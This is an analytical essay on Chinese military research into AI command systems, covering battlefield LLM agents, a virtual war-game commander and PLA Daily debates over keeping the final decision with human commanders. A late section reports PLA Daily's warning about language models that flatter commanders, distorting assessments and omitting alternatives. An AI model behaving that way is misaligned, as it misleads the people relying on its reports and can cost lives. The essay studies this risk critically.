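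The newer experiment comes from a team under Bo Huang at the National University of Defense Technology, whose paper appeared on 12 March 2026. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), the team built an agent around large language models for a battalion headquarters. It combines live battlefield data and fragmentary reports into a running account of the fight, then shows the commander the most important items, where the dangers are, and what information is missing. As described there, the agent neither chooses a plan nor gives an order, so the decision stays with the headquarters.

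The list of missing information is the most useful part of the design for human judgment. A stated gap ("no report from the left flank for twenty minutes") gives the commander a reason to send someone to look, whereas a ranked summary alone would hide it. But the agent can list only the gaps it recognises. In *Algorithm and simulation of automatic recommendation based on information requirements*, a paper from the same journal, Cai, Zhang and Lu instead have the commander first state what information is needed, and an algorithm then finds reports whose text resembles the request. This lets the commander decide what matters, but the algorithm finds nothing the commander did not think to ask about.

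Huang's team tested the agent in a simulated amphibious landing, as troops and armour pushed inland from a beachhead. They compared it with five military experts who averaged 12 years of service and experience in research on amphibious warfare. Headlines call the experts commanders, but that description does not establish that they were. The two most widely reported results were a 43 per cent gain in speed and a score above 90 per cent for recalling vital information under electronic jamming. Both figures come from press accounts of the paper, which differ on what the figures measure.

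CW Pakistan reports that the agent let the command team act 43 per cent faster than before, which compares people who have the tool with people who lack it. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders, which compares a machine with people. Only the first comparison would test decision support, and it also fits better with an agent that sorts information and leaves the choice to others. Even in that account, the figure is ambiguous, because a decision that used to take ten minutes would take 5.7 minutes if the time fell by 43 per cent, but about 7 minutes if the speed rose by 43 per cent.

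The other figure, for recall, has a similar problem. CW Pakistan describes it as the accuracy with which the agent remembered data during jamming, and The Defense Post as its accuracy in identifying relevant information. In information retrieval, recall is the share of all relevant items that a system finds. If 20 of 500 reports matter and the agent finds 18, its recall is 90 per cent. Its recall would be the same if it also returned 200 irrelevant reports, so a commander would want to know its precision, the share of what it returns that is relevant. Neither account gives a precision figure. The two missed reports might also be important ones, such as reports of a minefield, and recall would not reflect that.

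Speed and recall don't show whether the headquarters made better decisions. With only five experts in the comparison, one slow person could also account for a good part of the machine's apparent lead. For example, if four experts needed ten minutes and the fifth needed twenty, the average would rise from ten to twelve. The press accounts don't include any limitations that Huang's team acknowledged or the number of times it ran the landing.

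The claim that the PLA has deployed the agent is even weaker. CW Pakistan describes the agent as deployed, but its evidence is that the developers embedded it in a command information platform that can support a battalion. The Defense Post mentions only testing. Embedding the agent in such a platform goes beyond a laboratory demonstration, but neither account names a battalion that uses it.

### A virtual commander for war games

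The older experiment gives software much more authority, but only over simulated troops. The PLA tests its war plans in simulations, and a simulation of a joint campaign needs a top commander to respond when events depart from the plan. Senior officers are too few and too busy to sit through hundreds of runs. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) describes a program designed to fill this role. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* dates the paper's first appearance to May 2024, before the printed issue of February 2025.

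Jia and colleagues built on the theory of naturalistic decision-making, which grew out of studies of how experienced people such as fire officers choose under time pressure. These people usually recognise the situation as similar to one they have met before and adapt what worked then. They seldom compare a list of options. The virtual commander likewise takes in the state of the simulated battle, searches its memory for similar cases, and puts together a workable plan for the simulated forces. If the battle goes badly, it identifies the new threat and plans again. Like Zhang and Meng's ideal commander, it looks for a satisfactory plan rather than the best one.

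The program also imitates human character and weakness. CASAWI's *WORLD'S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, a version of the *South China Morning Post*'s story that quotes the paper at some length, describes the program's initial personality as that of a seasoned strategist who is calm and not impulsive. The researchers can adjust this personality. The story contrasts two Chinese generals, the risk-taking Peng Dehuai and the cautious Lin Biao. Jia's team also limited the program's memory, so that it discards some of its knowledge when the memory is full, much as people forget.

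In the simulation, the program acts alone as the highest-level commander, which the paper calls "the sole core decision-making entity". The work aims to make it practical to hold "man-not-in-loop" runs, which are easier to organise and repeat. The team presents the model as a feasible solution to the shortage of commanders, but neither the paper's summary nor the press accounts mention a comparison with human officers. This is a serious gap because the program is supposed to stand in for a human commander. It could win every simulated battle and still be a poor substitute if no general would have fought that way. The team chose to cap the program's memory and does not describe the cap as a weakness, and the published summary lists no limitations.

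Chen writes in the *South China Morning Post* article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces and that the program is strictly confined to a laboratory at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Chen bases the claim of a prohibition on the principle that the Party commands the gun, under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. That principle determines which people have authority over the army. It is a good reason to doubt that the Party would accept a machine as supreme commander, but it is not a published rule on software.

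A program used only in the laboratory can still influence real decisions. Suppose a staff compares two war plans by simulating each 1,000 times with a virtual commander. If the commander is set to be cautious, plan A succeeds in 700 runs and plan B in 600, so the staff would recommend A. If it is set to be bold, A succeeds in 500 runs and B still in 600, so the staff would recommend B. Whoever sets the commander's personality therefore strongly influences which plan is chosen, and the general who approves the plan may never learn that the setting existed.

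### Later designs

Papers from 2025 and 2026 apply language models to more of the command cycle. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) built a planner for battlefield tasks around DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The planner first draws up an overall plan, then evaluates the original tasks and updates them as the battle changes. A memory module keeps track of earlier decisions and fills in what a vague question leaves out. Unlike Huang's agent, which only informs the commander, this one drafts and revises the plan. In experiments it planned well and followed instructions, though these results are stronger evidence about the model than about how officers would use it.

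For tactical war games, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) prefer to combine large language models with older methods such as behaviour trees, which are branching sets of rules that a programmer writes in advance. They add the language model because older agents adapt badly, use simple strategies and cost a lot to build. Keeping some of the written rules helps human control, because an officer can read a rule beforehand but can't read a language model's next answer until the model produces it.

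On an aircraft carrier, the more immediate problem is turning messages about flight operations into data that a scheduling program can use. *面向舰载航空枢纽作业解析的领域大模型构建方法* ("Building a Specialised Large Model to Interpret Carrier Air Operations") describes a model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that is small enough to run on board. It was trained using a larger cloud model to extract six kinds of information, including predictions and signs of abnormal events. A knowledge base and a file of past cases help check and correct its answers. Its average score rose about 38 per cent, from 13.3 to 18.4, which put it level with human experts. This is the clearest measured comparison with people in any of these later designs, but it covers only reading, not decision-making. The output is meant to be used to generate flight schedules automatically, so a misreading could affect the schedule before an officer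 sees the error or the schedule, unless the scheduling program catches it.

Other bodies under the Central Military Commission are working on similar tools. Li, Liu and Zheng (2026) adapted a small general-purpose model to extract names, places and events from open-source text in *一种面向特定信息领域的大模型命名实体识别方法* ("A Large-Model Method of Named-Entity Recognition for a Specific Information Field"). Two of the three are from a unit of the commission's Political and Legal Affairs Commission. They report that the work cost little, which helps explain the small budgets in the CSET sample. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, has its own command model. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2024) presented an early version in *"Aiwu Large Model+"*, tested how well it understood military terms, and wanted to extend it to controlling crewed and uncrewed platforms.

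*Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a command model connected to a shared store of military data. One sample question is how a commander usually reaches a decision. The model's answer begins with a detailed analysis of the enemy, which the commander carries out personally, followed by a judgment of the situation and then a plan. The model has learned this traditional procedure from its training material, although its designers want it to take over part of the work.

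A Chinese paper dated 2026 may describe work on models that are long out of date, because publication can be slow. Qiu and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2024, and it came out in March 2026. *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system based on large model* (Jin and Bao, 2026) took more than two years to be published. The PLA's laboratories could therefore be well ahead of what their journals print.

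### Evidence of fielding

Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, makes the most advanced system reported to have been used in a military exercise. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how its Intelligent Precision Strike System sent out drones during a PLA exercise and used their data to model the battlefield and track targets. The system then devised strike plans, distributed firing information and executed follow-up strikes. These functions include the two steps missing from the CSET requests. Defense One (2025) connects the product with the PLA's new Information Support Force and judges that such capabilities "blur the line between human oversight and machine execution". The published description leaves open whether an officer approved each strike or only the first, and the answer would determine which side of that line the system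 is on.

A narrower example comes from the navy. Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an official announcement of 30 March that the frigate *Qinzhou* is getting an algorithm to reveal blind spots in air defence. The announcement is specific about the ship and the function, but it describes an upgrade in progress and came with praise from state media. Analysts told the outlet that China is being selective about how it uses AI rather than expecting to dominate the field quickly.

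The best account from ordinary units is of training. Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) watched a Rocket Force brigade defend its position against a simulated drone for *用好AI为战斗力赋能，"虚拟战场"越来越接近实战* ("Using AI Well to Strengthen Combat Power: The 'Virtual Battlefield' Comes Ever Closer to Real War"), a PLA Daily report of 16 October. An operator called up the data, and the commander judged the threat to be high and ordered the unit to its highest readiness. After jamming failed, a weapon vehicle followed the drone while its system corrected the aim for wind, humidity and the target's movement. AI ran the opposing force and analysed the brigade's performance, but the reporters describe no program that recommended a course of action. The analysis shows which teams reacted slowly. If the brigade scored its commanders in the same way, they would have a reason to decide quickly, and if a future system recommended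 actions, accepting its recommendation would be the quickest choice.

A newspaper feature shows a brigade at its best, and nobody outside China can say how typical it is. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces because they lack reliable access to information. It also treats AI-enabled command as a distant prospect. The 2026 designs suggest that this view is too cautious for software that assists a staff, though perhaps not for software that runs a headquarters. Political pressure to move faster is strong. Sizov's version of the Bloomberg report adds that Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI at a Politburo study session in July 2026.

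Testing may hold some of these systems back. Jin and Bao consider trials an important way to evaluate military AI, but find that traditional methods of analysing test data work poorly for it. They propose interpreting the results with language models and causal inference, methods for separating causes from coincidences. The people who approve a new command system would then depend on one language model's analysis to decide whether to trust another. Jin and Bao set out an architecture and the key techniques, and call their paper a preliminary exploration.

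## Why Chinese military writers reserve the final decision for the commander

PLA writers who defend the commander's authority point to commanders' skill, but they also argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war, that machines lack self-awareness and originality, and that war depends on human values. They rely most on the argument about responsibility, which is also the one that technical progress weakens least.

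### Who answers for the decision

PLA writers conclude that a person should make the final decision because war kills people and somebody must answer for how an army fights it. An algorithm cannot, since nobody can punish it and it has nothing to lose. Lim cites a 2025 article in PLA Daily whose author argues that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The position predates today's language models. In 2018 another contributor called people the "leading factor" in war, however far AI might advance.

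The PLA Daily article of 3 December 2026 on command skill lists the elements of human wisdom as understanding complex situations, seeing into the nature of war, judging values and, last, ultimate responsibility. Software may acquire the ability to understand a situation, but no amount of computing power can give it responsibility, which people assign to one another. The article's stated aim is to "reaffirm and strengthen" (重新确认并强化) the irreplaceable part of human wisdom in war, which suggests that this part is no longer taken for granted.

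The argument from responsibility establishes only that someone must answer for a decision, though, and an army can hold a person responsible for a decision he didn't make. A ship's captain answers for a grounding that happened while he was asleep, and a general could likewise answer for whatever the software ordered overnight. To rule this out, PLA writers need the further premise that it is unfair or useless to hold people responsible for choices they had no real chance to change. That premise is reasonable, but it requires much more than a commander's signature. The commander would need enough time and information to reject a recommendation, and enough standing to do so without being punished.

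Responsibility may even discourage a commander from rejecting the software's recommendation. In the river example, the software recommends the bridge, but the brigade commander suspects hidden charges there and estimates a 50 per cent chance of success, against 55 per cent at the ford. If failure brought the same punishment either way, the commander would choose the ford, which has a 45 per cent risk of failure instead of 50. But if superiors punish a failure twice as heavily when the commander has overruled the software, the expected punishment is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the bridge and 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 for the ford. A prudent officer would then attack over the bridge despite suspecting that it is mined. Even a 12 per cent heavier punishment would be enough to change the choice, because 0.5 ÷ 0.45 is about 1.11.

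The commander at the river makes the final decision and answers for it, but he defers out of fear instead of using his own judgment. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes a related failure, not only in China, in which commanders defer to a machine because they trust its output too readily. This tendency is called automation bias. The signed order looks the same whether the commander deferred out of fear or trust.

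### Self-awareness and originality

A PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024 describes AI as lacking self-awareness, confined within predefined algorithmic boundaries and often unoriginal, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, which reprints a *South China Morning Post* report. In the article's account, human commanders adapt to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, and they can reflect on their own actions, refine their plans and take responsibility for the result.

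If self-awareness means noticing one's own errors, software can already do some of that. The battalion agent from the National University of Defense Technology lists information it is missing, and Zhang and Meng want a system that revises its assumptions when facts refute a conclusion. If self-awareness means consciousness, it is hard to see why a program would need it to predict a counter-attack. Consciousness matters more for blame, since there is little point in punishing something that feels nothing, so in this sense the objection is part of the argument from responsibility.

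The point about originality is a claim about performance. It was already doubtful when the article appeared, and it is weaker now. AlphaZero had found strong moves that nobody taught it years earlier, large language models do not follow a list of prewritten rules, and AI systems have become far more inventive since the article was published. The argument is stronger if limited to unfamiliar situations. An enemy tries to create situations unlike anything in the training data, and a military that has fought few recent wars has little data to train on. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy*, from the American research institute FPRI, accordingly advises the United States and its allies to use unpredictable manoeuvres against AI-assisted Chinese planning. But surprise works on human commanders too, so this is a reason to compare the two in trials rather than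 assume that the person will cope better.

The 2024 article describes two models of command that do not quite match. In one, "humans plan and AI executes", with some human oversight. In the other, machines analyse data and suggest actions, while "final decisions rest with human commanders". The second model has a person choose before anything happens, whereas the first has AI act at the stage where events move fastest and a supervisor can do least. The article also cites autonomous missile defence as a case where operators typically keep the final decision for accountability. This example is awkward because Yuan Yun and his colleagues had singled out missile defence in 2019 as a task in which AI should have the authority to attack.

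Another reason given in the article is that a human decision guards against errors from AI's "black-box nature", meaning that nobody can follow how the system reached its answer. But a commander who cannot see why the software recommends the bridge cannot check its reasoning either. The commander can still compare its answer with a scout's report, so the safeguard depends on how good the commander's other sources are.

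### Human values and artificial general intelligence

Three weeks later PLA Daily gave a full page to "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. They take artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI on a par with human intelligence. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so he is familiar with what machines can do for planners.

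Rong and Hu accept much of what the optimists expect. They think AGI would far exceed people in speed and breadth of knowledge, and they reject the idea that it would merely improve existing weapons. But they hold that wars are ultimately decided by "human nature" (人性), which is shaped by culture, history, behaviour and values and which no technology can easily reproduce in full. They conclude that people cannot hand all ethical and political questions to AI, or expect it to develop human nature on its own. They add that AI will never be free of bias, since people train it, and that somebody might misuse it in a moment of passion. This last point is a poor argument for human control, because the danger comes from the person using the AI.

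Rong and Hu are less certain about weapons. If people keep the authority to fire, AGI loses much of its power to deter an enemy, but if they give it up, machines with no relation to human life decide who dies. Rong and Hu leave this dilemma open, along with most of the questions they raise. They also mention the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. If this holds for AI, a rule that commanders decide would not help for long, because it gives them no way to enforce it.

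Rong and Hu also cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose argument is an even bigger problem for relying on the commander's final decision. Harari has argued that computers need not send out killer robots, because they can get people to pull the trigger themselves. Rong and Hu connect this with faked images and false battlefield information. But accurate information can have a similar effect when software chooses which parts of it appear on the screen, so a person can make every final decision in a war while a program determines what that person believes.

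The argument from values is clearest where more data would not help. Suppose the brigade's software calculates that shelling the town before the attack would raise the chance of success from 58 to 75 per cent and kill about 200 civilians. Whether the 17-point gain is worth 200 lives is a value judgment. The software can make a recommendation if somebody specifies how many percentage points a life is worth. It would then recommend shelling only if that figure were below 0.085 (17 ÷ 200). Whoever set the figure, perhaps years earlier in an office, has largely made the decision.

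Someone has to supply the human values, but it need not be the commander. Rong and Hu write about human control and oversight in general, and about "aligning" AI with human values, which is work for designers as much as for generals. Reserving the choice for a commander requires a claim about who has the authority to decide what a town is worth, and in the PLA that question involves the Party.

### Doubts about the commander's experience

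Other PLA writers have less faith in the commander's personal talents. An essay of 18 May 2021 in PLA Daily (解放军报 2021) already described decisions that rest on commanders' experience alone as "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). It puts the cycle of observing, deciding and acting at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones in Nagorno-Karabakh were striking targets almost as soon as they found them. The series probably compares unlike things, since one armed drone does much less than the staff of an air campaign. Even so, the trend leaves less time for any commander who wants to approve each strike.

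In their PLA Daily essay of November 2026, Zhang and Meng question the art of command itself. They consider a commander's intuition hidden, subjective and hard to pass on except through books and apprenticeship. They propose a database of past wars, exercises and peacetime operations, from which software would extract lessons that any commander could call up quickly. The art of command would then become a resource of the system that the army could accumulate and improve, rather than belonging to a few military geniuses with sudden insights.

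If they are right, losing an experienced general matters less than it used to. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat take the opposite view of experience. They follow the Prussian theorist Clausewitz in valuing *coup d'œil*, the ability to take in a whole situation at a glance, and argue that commanders develop it through practice and sustain it through experience. A database could supply the lessons while taking away the practice that teaches an officer how to use them. Western officers and scholars disagree about this too. Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras argued in a 2024 series that human intuition is not indispensable, and War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, invited them to discuss their argument on its podcast.

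None of this touches responsibility. A database may hold more experience than any general, but a court martial cannot try it.

### How often PLA Daily affirms the commander's authority

Quotations cannot show which view predominates, because anyone who picks from thousands of articles can find support for opposing views. Larry Wortzel, a former US military attaché in Beijing, reached a very different conclusion from the one these articles suggest. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he found plans in Chinese military writings for extensive and unrestrained robot weapons, which he concluded contradict Xi's promises about responsible use of military AI. His subject was weapons, however, and many PLA writers do accept looser control over those.

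Counting articles is a partial remedy. Of the 145,000 articles in the collection, Lim selected roughly 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control. The search matched combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases in the full texts; neither a person nor an automated classifier sorted the articles. An article counted if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". An article that used "human-in-the-loop" only to predict that the practice would disappear might be counted by mistake, depending on the other words the search required.

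| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

At the 2018 rate, the newspaper would have printed about 117 articles affirming the commander's authority in 2025. About 72 of the 108 articles it added therefore came from the growth in AI coverage, and only 36 came from affirming that authority at a higher rate. If it had printed fourteen more such articles in 2018, the rate would not have increased.

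Articles that link AI to command are a fairer basis for comparison, since a report on a cargo drone has little reason to mention who decides. The number of these articles roughly tripled, and relative to that number, affirmations of the commander's role rose very little, if at all. The counts show that Chinese military writers kept affirming that role through seven years of growing enthusiasm for AI. They are weaker evidence about dissent, because Lim reports almost no support for replacing commanders but does not count the articles that favour delegating decisions to machines.

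### The commander and the Party

The defence of human command in PLA Daily sounds professional rather than political. Its authors write about commanders, battlefields and the chain of command, and in Lim's collection this operational language is well over 20 times as common as the language of party control. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio. Professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the PLA, and an author who defends the commander's prerogatives also defends the officer corps against encroachment by algorithms or political actors.

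The commander has the final say over the software, but the Party can still overrule the commander's decision. The PLA pairs commanders with political commissars, who are formally their equals, though the commander directs the fighting. Party committees settle major questions collectively. SOFREP's *The Paper Dragon's Claws*, a hostile commentary, claims that commissars have as much authority as commanders or more, and describes the result as paralysis. Above them, the Chairman Responsibility System concentrates military authority in Xi.

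A PLA officer is responsible to superiors and party bodies that can investigate, demote or expel him. Western officers also answer to their superiors, but they face courts and legislatures that no single party controls. The Party therefore has its own reason to want a person making the final decision, because it cannot discipline an algorithm. This is an inference from how the system works, and Lim finds that PLA Daily does not defend commanders as embodiments of party authority.

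The same system shapes delegation. A PLA Daily article on "flexible command" (柔性指挥), published on 18 October 2026, promoted more agile procedures and "dynamic delegation" (动态授权), but on the condition that command remain centralised and unified. Presumably the higher level lends authority as the situation requires and can take it back. *China Bets Big on Military AI*, published by the American policy institute CEPA, suggests that centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from making good use of decision-support systems. That probably depends on what the software does. A program that gives a battalion its own picture of the battle is wasted if the battalion must wait for orders anyway, but a centralised army could make very good use of one that lets a single headquarters control 80 aircraft.

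Leaders could delegate authority to a machine as easily as to a battalion commander, and the machine would have no patrons or rivals in the officer corps. That might appeal to leaders who doubt their officers' loyalty.

### Whether AI is meant to make up for distrusted officers

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that such doubts help explain the PLA's interest in AI. They write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that it could not keep up in a fast-changing conflict. They warn that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to weak, inexperienced officers, and that relying too much on computer analysis could lead it to misread an adversary's signals. In the summary of their earlier CSET procurement study, they present AI as the PLA's way of compensating for perceived weaknesses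 in its officer corps, but in the conclusions they say only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in it for that reason.

The weakness is easy to document. PLA leaders have complained for years about the "five incapables", and FPRI notes that China has not fought a major conflict since its 1979 war with Vietnam. Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that the Pentagon sees continuing problems with commanders' proficiency. The motive is harder to establish, because a request for planning software does not show why an office wanted it. The United States is developing such software too, although its officers have far more experience of war, and Foreign Affairs itself lists several American programmes.

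Events in 2026 made the question more pressing. On 24 January the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two top PLA officers with substantial operational experience. Liu's post, which oversees operational planning, fell vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim wrote in August that full generals led only two theatre commands, the Eastern and the Central, and cited an estimate that barely a fifth of key military leadership posts had permanent holders. The reason for the investigations remains uncertain, although some analysts think Zhang and Liu clashed with Xi over the pace of modernisation.

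Lim answers Bresnick and his co-authors by citing PLA Daily, which has upheld the commander's final authority since the early years of the AI boom. If AI is taking the place of weakened commanders, somebody is imposing that change on a military that has publicly committed itself to the opposite. Lim sees this as one reason to doubt that it will work. Another is that software that relies on officers' reports will reproduce any falsehoods that frightened officers put in them.

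The reply is weaker than it seems because it uses what the army publishes to answer a claim about what leaders want. The commission's own newspaper is unlikely to print that the commission's chairman prefers software to his generals. Criticism of officers does get published, as the "five incapables" show, but a proposal to replace their judgment would be harder to publish. Lim also does not deny that Xi may be trying to replace it, and suggests that AI may be Xi's bet that technology can offset the damage his political control has done to the PLA. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the army accepts the idea.

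Replacing an officer may also mean different things. Xi could rely on software more than on the commander without abolishing the commander's final decision, by putting inexperienced officers into acting posts and giving them recommendations they do not feel able to refuse. An officer who has watched superiors disappear may well expect the consequences of failing against the software's advice to outweigh the extra 12 per cent that decided the choice at the river. PLA Daily could then keep affirming the commander's authority, and its description of the procedure would be correct. Data on how often commanders overrule their software, and what happens to their careers afterwards, would be much better evidence, but the PLA is not known to have published any.

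## The risks of relying on AI that Chinese military writers describe

A commander who keeps the final decision can still decide badly if the software's output misleads him. PLA writers have discussed this danger for years. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 whose authors discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it. This is sensible, but because engineers also recommend improvements to things that work, it probably makes the authors look more worried than they were.

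### Opaque reasoning and false precision

A neural network derives its answer from a huge number of numerical weights, which nobody can read as reasons. Several of the Chinese writers Bresnick cites call this lack of explainability a main obstacle to using AI. Some fear that commanders will reject recommendations they don't understand. Others fear automation bias, in which commanders trust the software too much. Both errors arise because a commander who cannot follow the software's reasoning has to judge it largely by its record, and the PLA has not fought a recent war in which to build one.

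The proposed remedies are modest. One author expected explainability to become a focus of AI research, another advised caution in applying military AI at all, and a third warned about opaque algorithms in nuclear command and early warning. Zhang and Meng, writing in PLA Daily in November 2026, are much less worried. They welcome a shift from what people can understand (看得懂) to what machines can calculate (算得出), but if no person can perceive a correlation, a commander can check it only by waiting for the result.

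Opacity also hides uncertainty from commanders. On 5 November 2026, in 透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性 ("A Close Look at Uncertainty in Intelligentized Command"), PLA Daily accepted that wider sensing, faster calculation and more precise action have made the battlefield more transparent. But it argued that technology has not removed uncertainty from command, and that uncertainty is now present, though less visible, at every step. If a system identifies a unit, locates it, forecasts its next move and plans a response, and each step is right nine times in ten, all four are right only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), but the commander sees only the plan.

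In the river example, attacking over the bridge had a 58 per cent chance of success, against 55 for the ford, but the bridge figure assumed a 70 per cent probability that the bridge would stand. If the evidence supports any probability from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of success over the bridge is between 50 and 66 per cent, and the ford could well be better. A commander who saw that range on the screen would know to find out more about the bridge, whereas showing a single figure could make the analysis look finished.

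Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao make a related argument in a PLA Daily column of 21 June 2026 on "precise command" (精确指挥). They think that a mechanical faith in precision leads to misjudgment and rigid tactics, and that too much information can create new kinds of uncertainty. They add that detailed information tempts senior commanders to interfere in small matters, which stifles their subordinates' initiative. They want commanders to base how closely they control a unit on the task, the surroundings and the unit's ability, and to practise making decisions with incomplete information.

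That last remedy, rewarding boldness in training, suits a commander who would otherwise wait for perfect information. It may be wrong for automation bias, because an officer trained this way is less likely to spend twenty minutes sending a drone under the bridge.

### Models that flatter the commander

The articles Bresnick reviewed were almost all written before ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, and flattery is a problem of the language models that followed. On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily called AI flattery a "severe threat". Liu Zhen, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (2026), reports that the article attributed the problem to training mechanisms and user feedback. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the training makes the model more likely to agree, even with a user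 who is plainly wrong.

According to the article, a flattering model distorts assessments and omits alternatives, which reinforces the user's prejudices and confirms choices already made. PLA Daily warned that using such models in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming would lead to more miscalculation, heavier losses and more collateral damage.

Suppose the brigade commander prefers the bridge but thinks there is only an even chance that it is the better crossing. An impartial program might endorse his preference 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 20 per cent of the time when he is wrong, so its agreement should raise his confidence to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. A program biased towards agreeing with him might endorse it 95 per cent of the time when he is right and 60 per cent of the time when he is wrong, so its agreement should raise his confidence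 to only 61 per cent. If he mistakes the biased program for an impartial one, he will be far too confident, even though he consulted it as instructed.

The procedure that Zhang and Meng recommend is highly vulnerable to flattery, because the model receives the commander's first hunch and can tailor its answer to it. PLA Daily called for action to keep flattery from harming operations. An obvious precaution would be to reverse the order, so that the software records its assessment before anyone types in the commander's view. Staff officers could also ask the same question twice, stating opposite preferences, and compare the answers. Both precautions are inexpensive but take time, and neither helps if the model has already learned the commander's preferences, as Wang Yuhu and Liu Wei's model must.

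### Scarce and skewed training data

Most AI systems learn from examples, and the PLA has few from war. Chinese military writers cited by Bresnick point out that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, while simulations are slow and expensive. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Combat would produce plenty of data from drones and intercepted messages, but that might not solve the problem. People would have to label the data, and in the confusion of a fight they may not know whether a blurred shape was a launcher or a lorry.

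Takagi found the same complaint in the 2023 PLA Daily articles, along with doubts specific to language models. The writers thought that a model like ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data, and that nobody could update it in real time. The second objection is now mostly out of date, because a current model can read new reports as they arrive, as the National University of Defense Technology's battalion agent does, though it still interprets them through what it learned before.

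Skewed data can do more harm than missing data because the output looks normal. Lim cites PLA Daily articles warning that a model trained on a skewed sample may direct fire at secondary targets. For instance, if the exercises that supplied the sample had many supply trucks but only two air-defence radars, the model might learn to find trucks very well and rank them too high. Other articles warn of a "high score, low ability" trap, a phrase commonly used in China to complain about pupils drilled for exams. A narrowly trained model does well in tests that resemble its training and badly elsewhere, so its test results give commanders false confidence.

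The Chinese writers Bresnick cites suggest addressing the scarcity of data by collecting it more deliberately, hiring commercial firms to process it, and combining it with human knowledge in a form that machines can use. They also suggest methods that need fewer examples, such as transfer learning, which applies what a model learned in one field to a similar one. These measures should help more with recognising ships or vehicles than with predicting an enemy general's decisions, because neither civilian firms nor simulations can provide records of how he has acted in a war.

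PLA Daily now writes about the data behind AI much more often. Lim counts some 340 articles in the newspaper that link AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Their share of all the newspaper's articles on AI rose from about 1 per cent in 2018 to 3 per cent in 2025. The share affirming the commander's authority rose by nearly a third over the same years, so worry about data has grown faster than either enthusiasm for AI or insistence on human command.

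### False reports from the PLA's own units

PLA Daily also writes about dishonest reporting. It used the phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and it uses terms for false or concealed reporting in 50 to 70 articles a year. The Central Military Commission condemned "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025.

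Lim searched but found no article pointing out that officers under political pressure, especially during the purges, have a reason to misreport, and that military AI may learn from their reports. More than a hundred articles discuss AI alongside data integrity, but they cover civilian statistical fraud, manipulation by an enemy and technical flaws in datasets.

The omission matters because software cannot easily correct this kind of error. If every battalion commander overstated the share of working vehicles by ten percentage points, a program could subtract ten. But a frightened commander may report 90 per cent when only 60 per cent of the vehicles work, while a secure one reports 90 when 85 per cent do. Software that uses only the reports would treat the two battalions as equal, and might send the weaker one on the longer march. Comparing reports with results would expose the difference,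 but in peacetime the same officers often supply the results.

Lim distinguishes programs that depend on human reports, such as readiness, supply and personnel records, from those that work mainly with sensor data, such as software for tracking submarines. The first group is exposed, and it includes the tools that would compensate for weak commanders.

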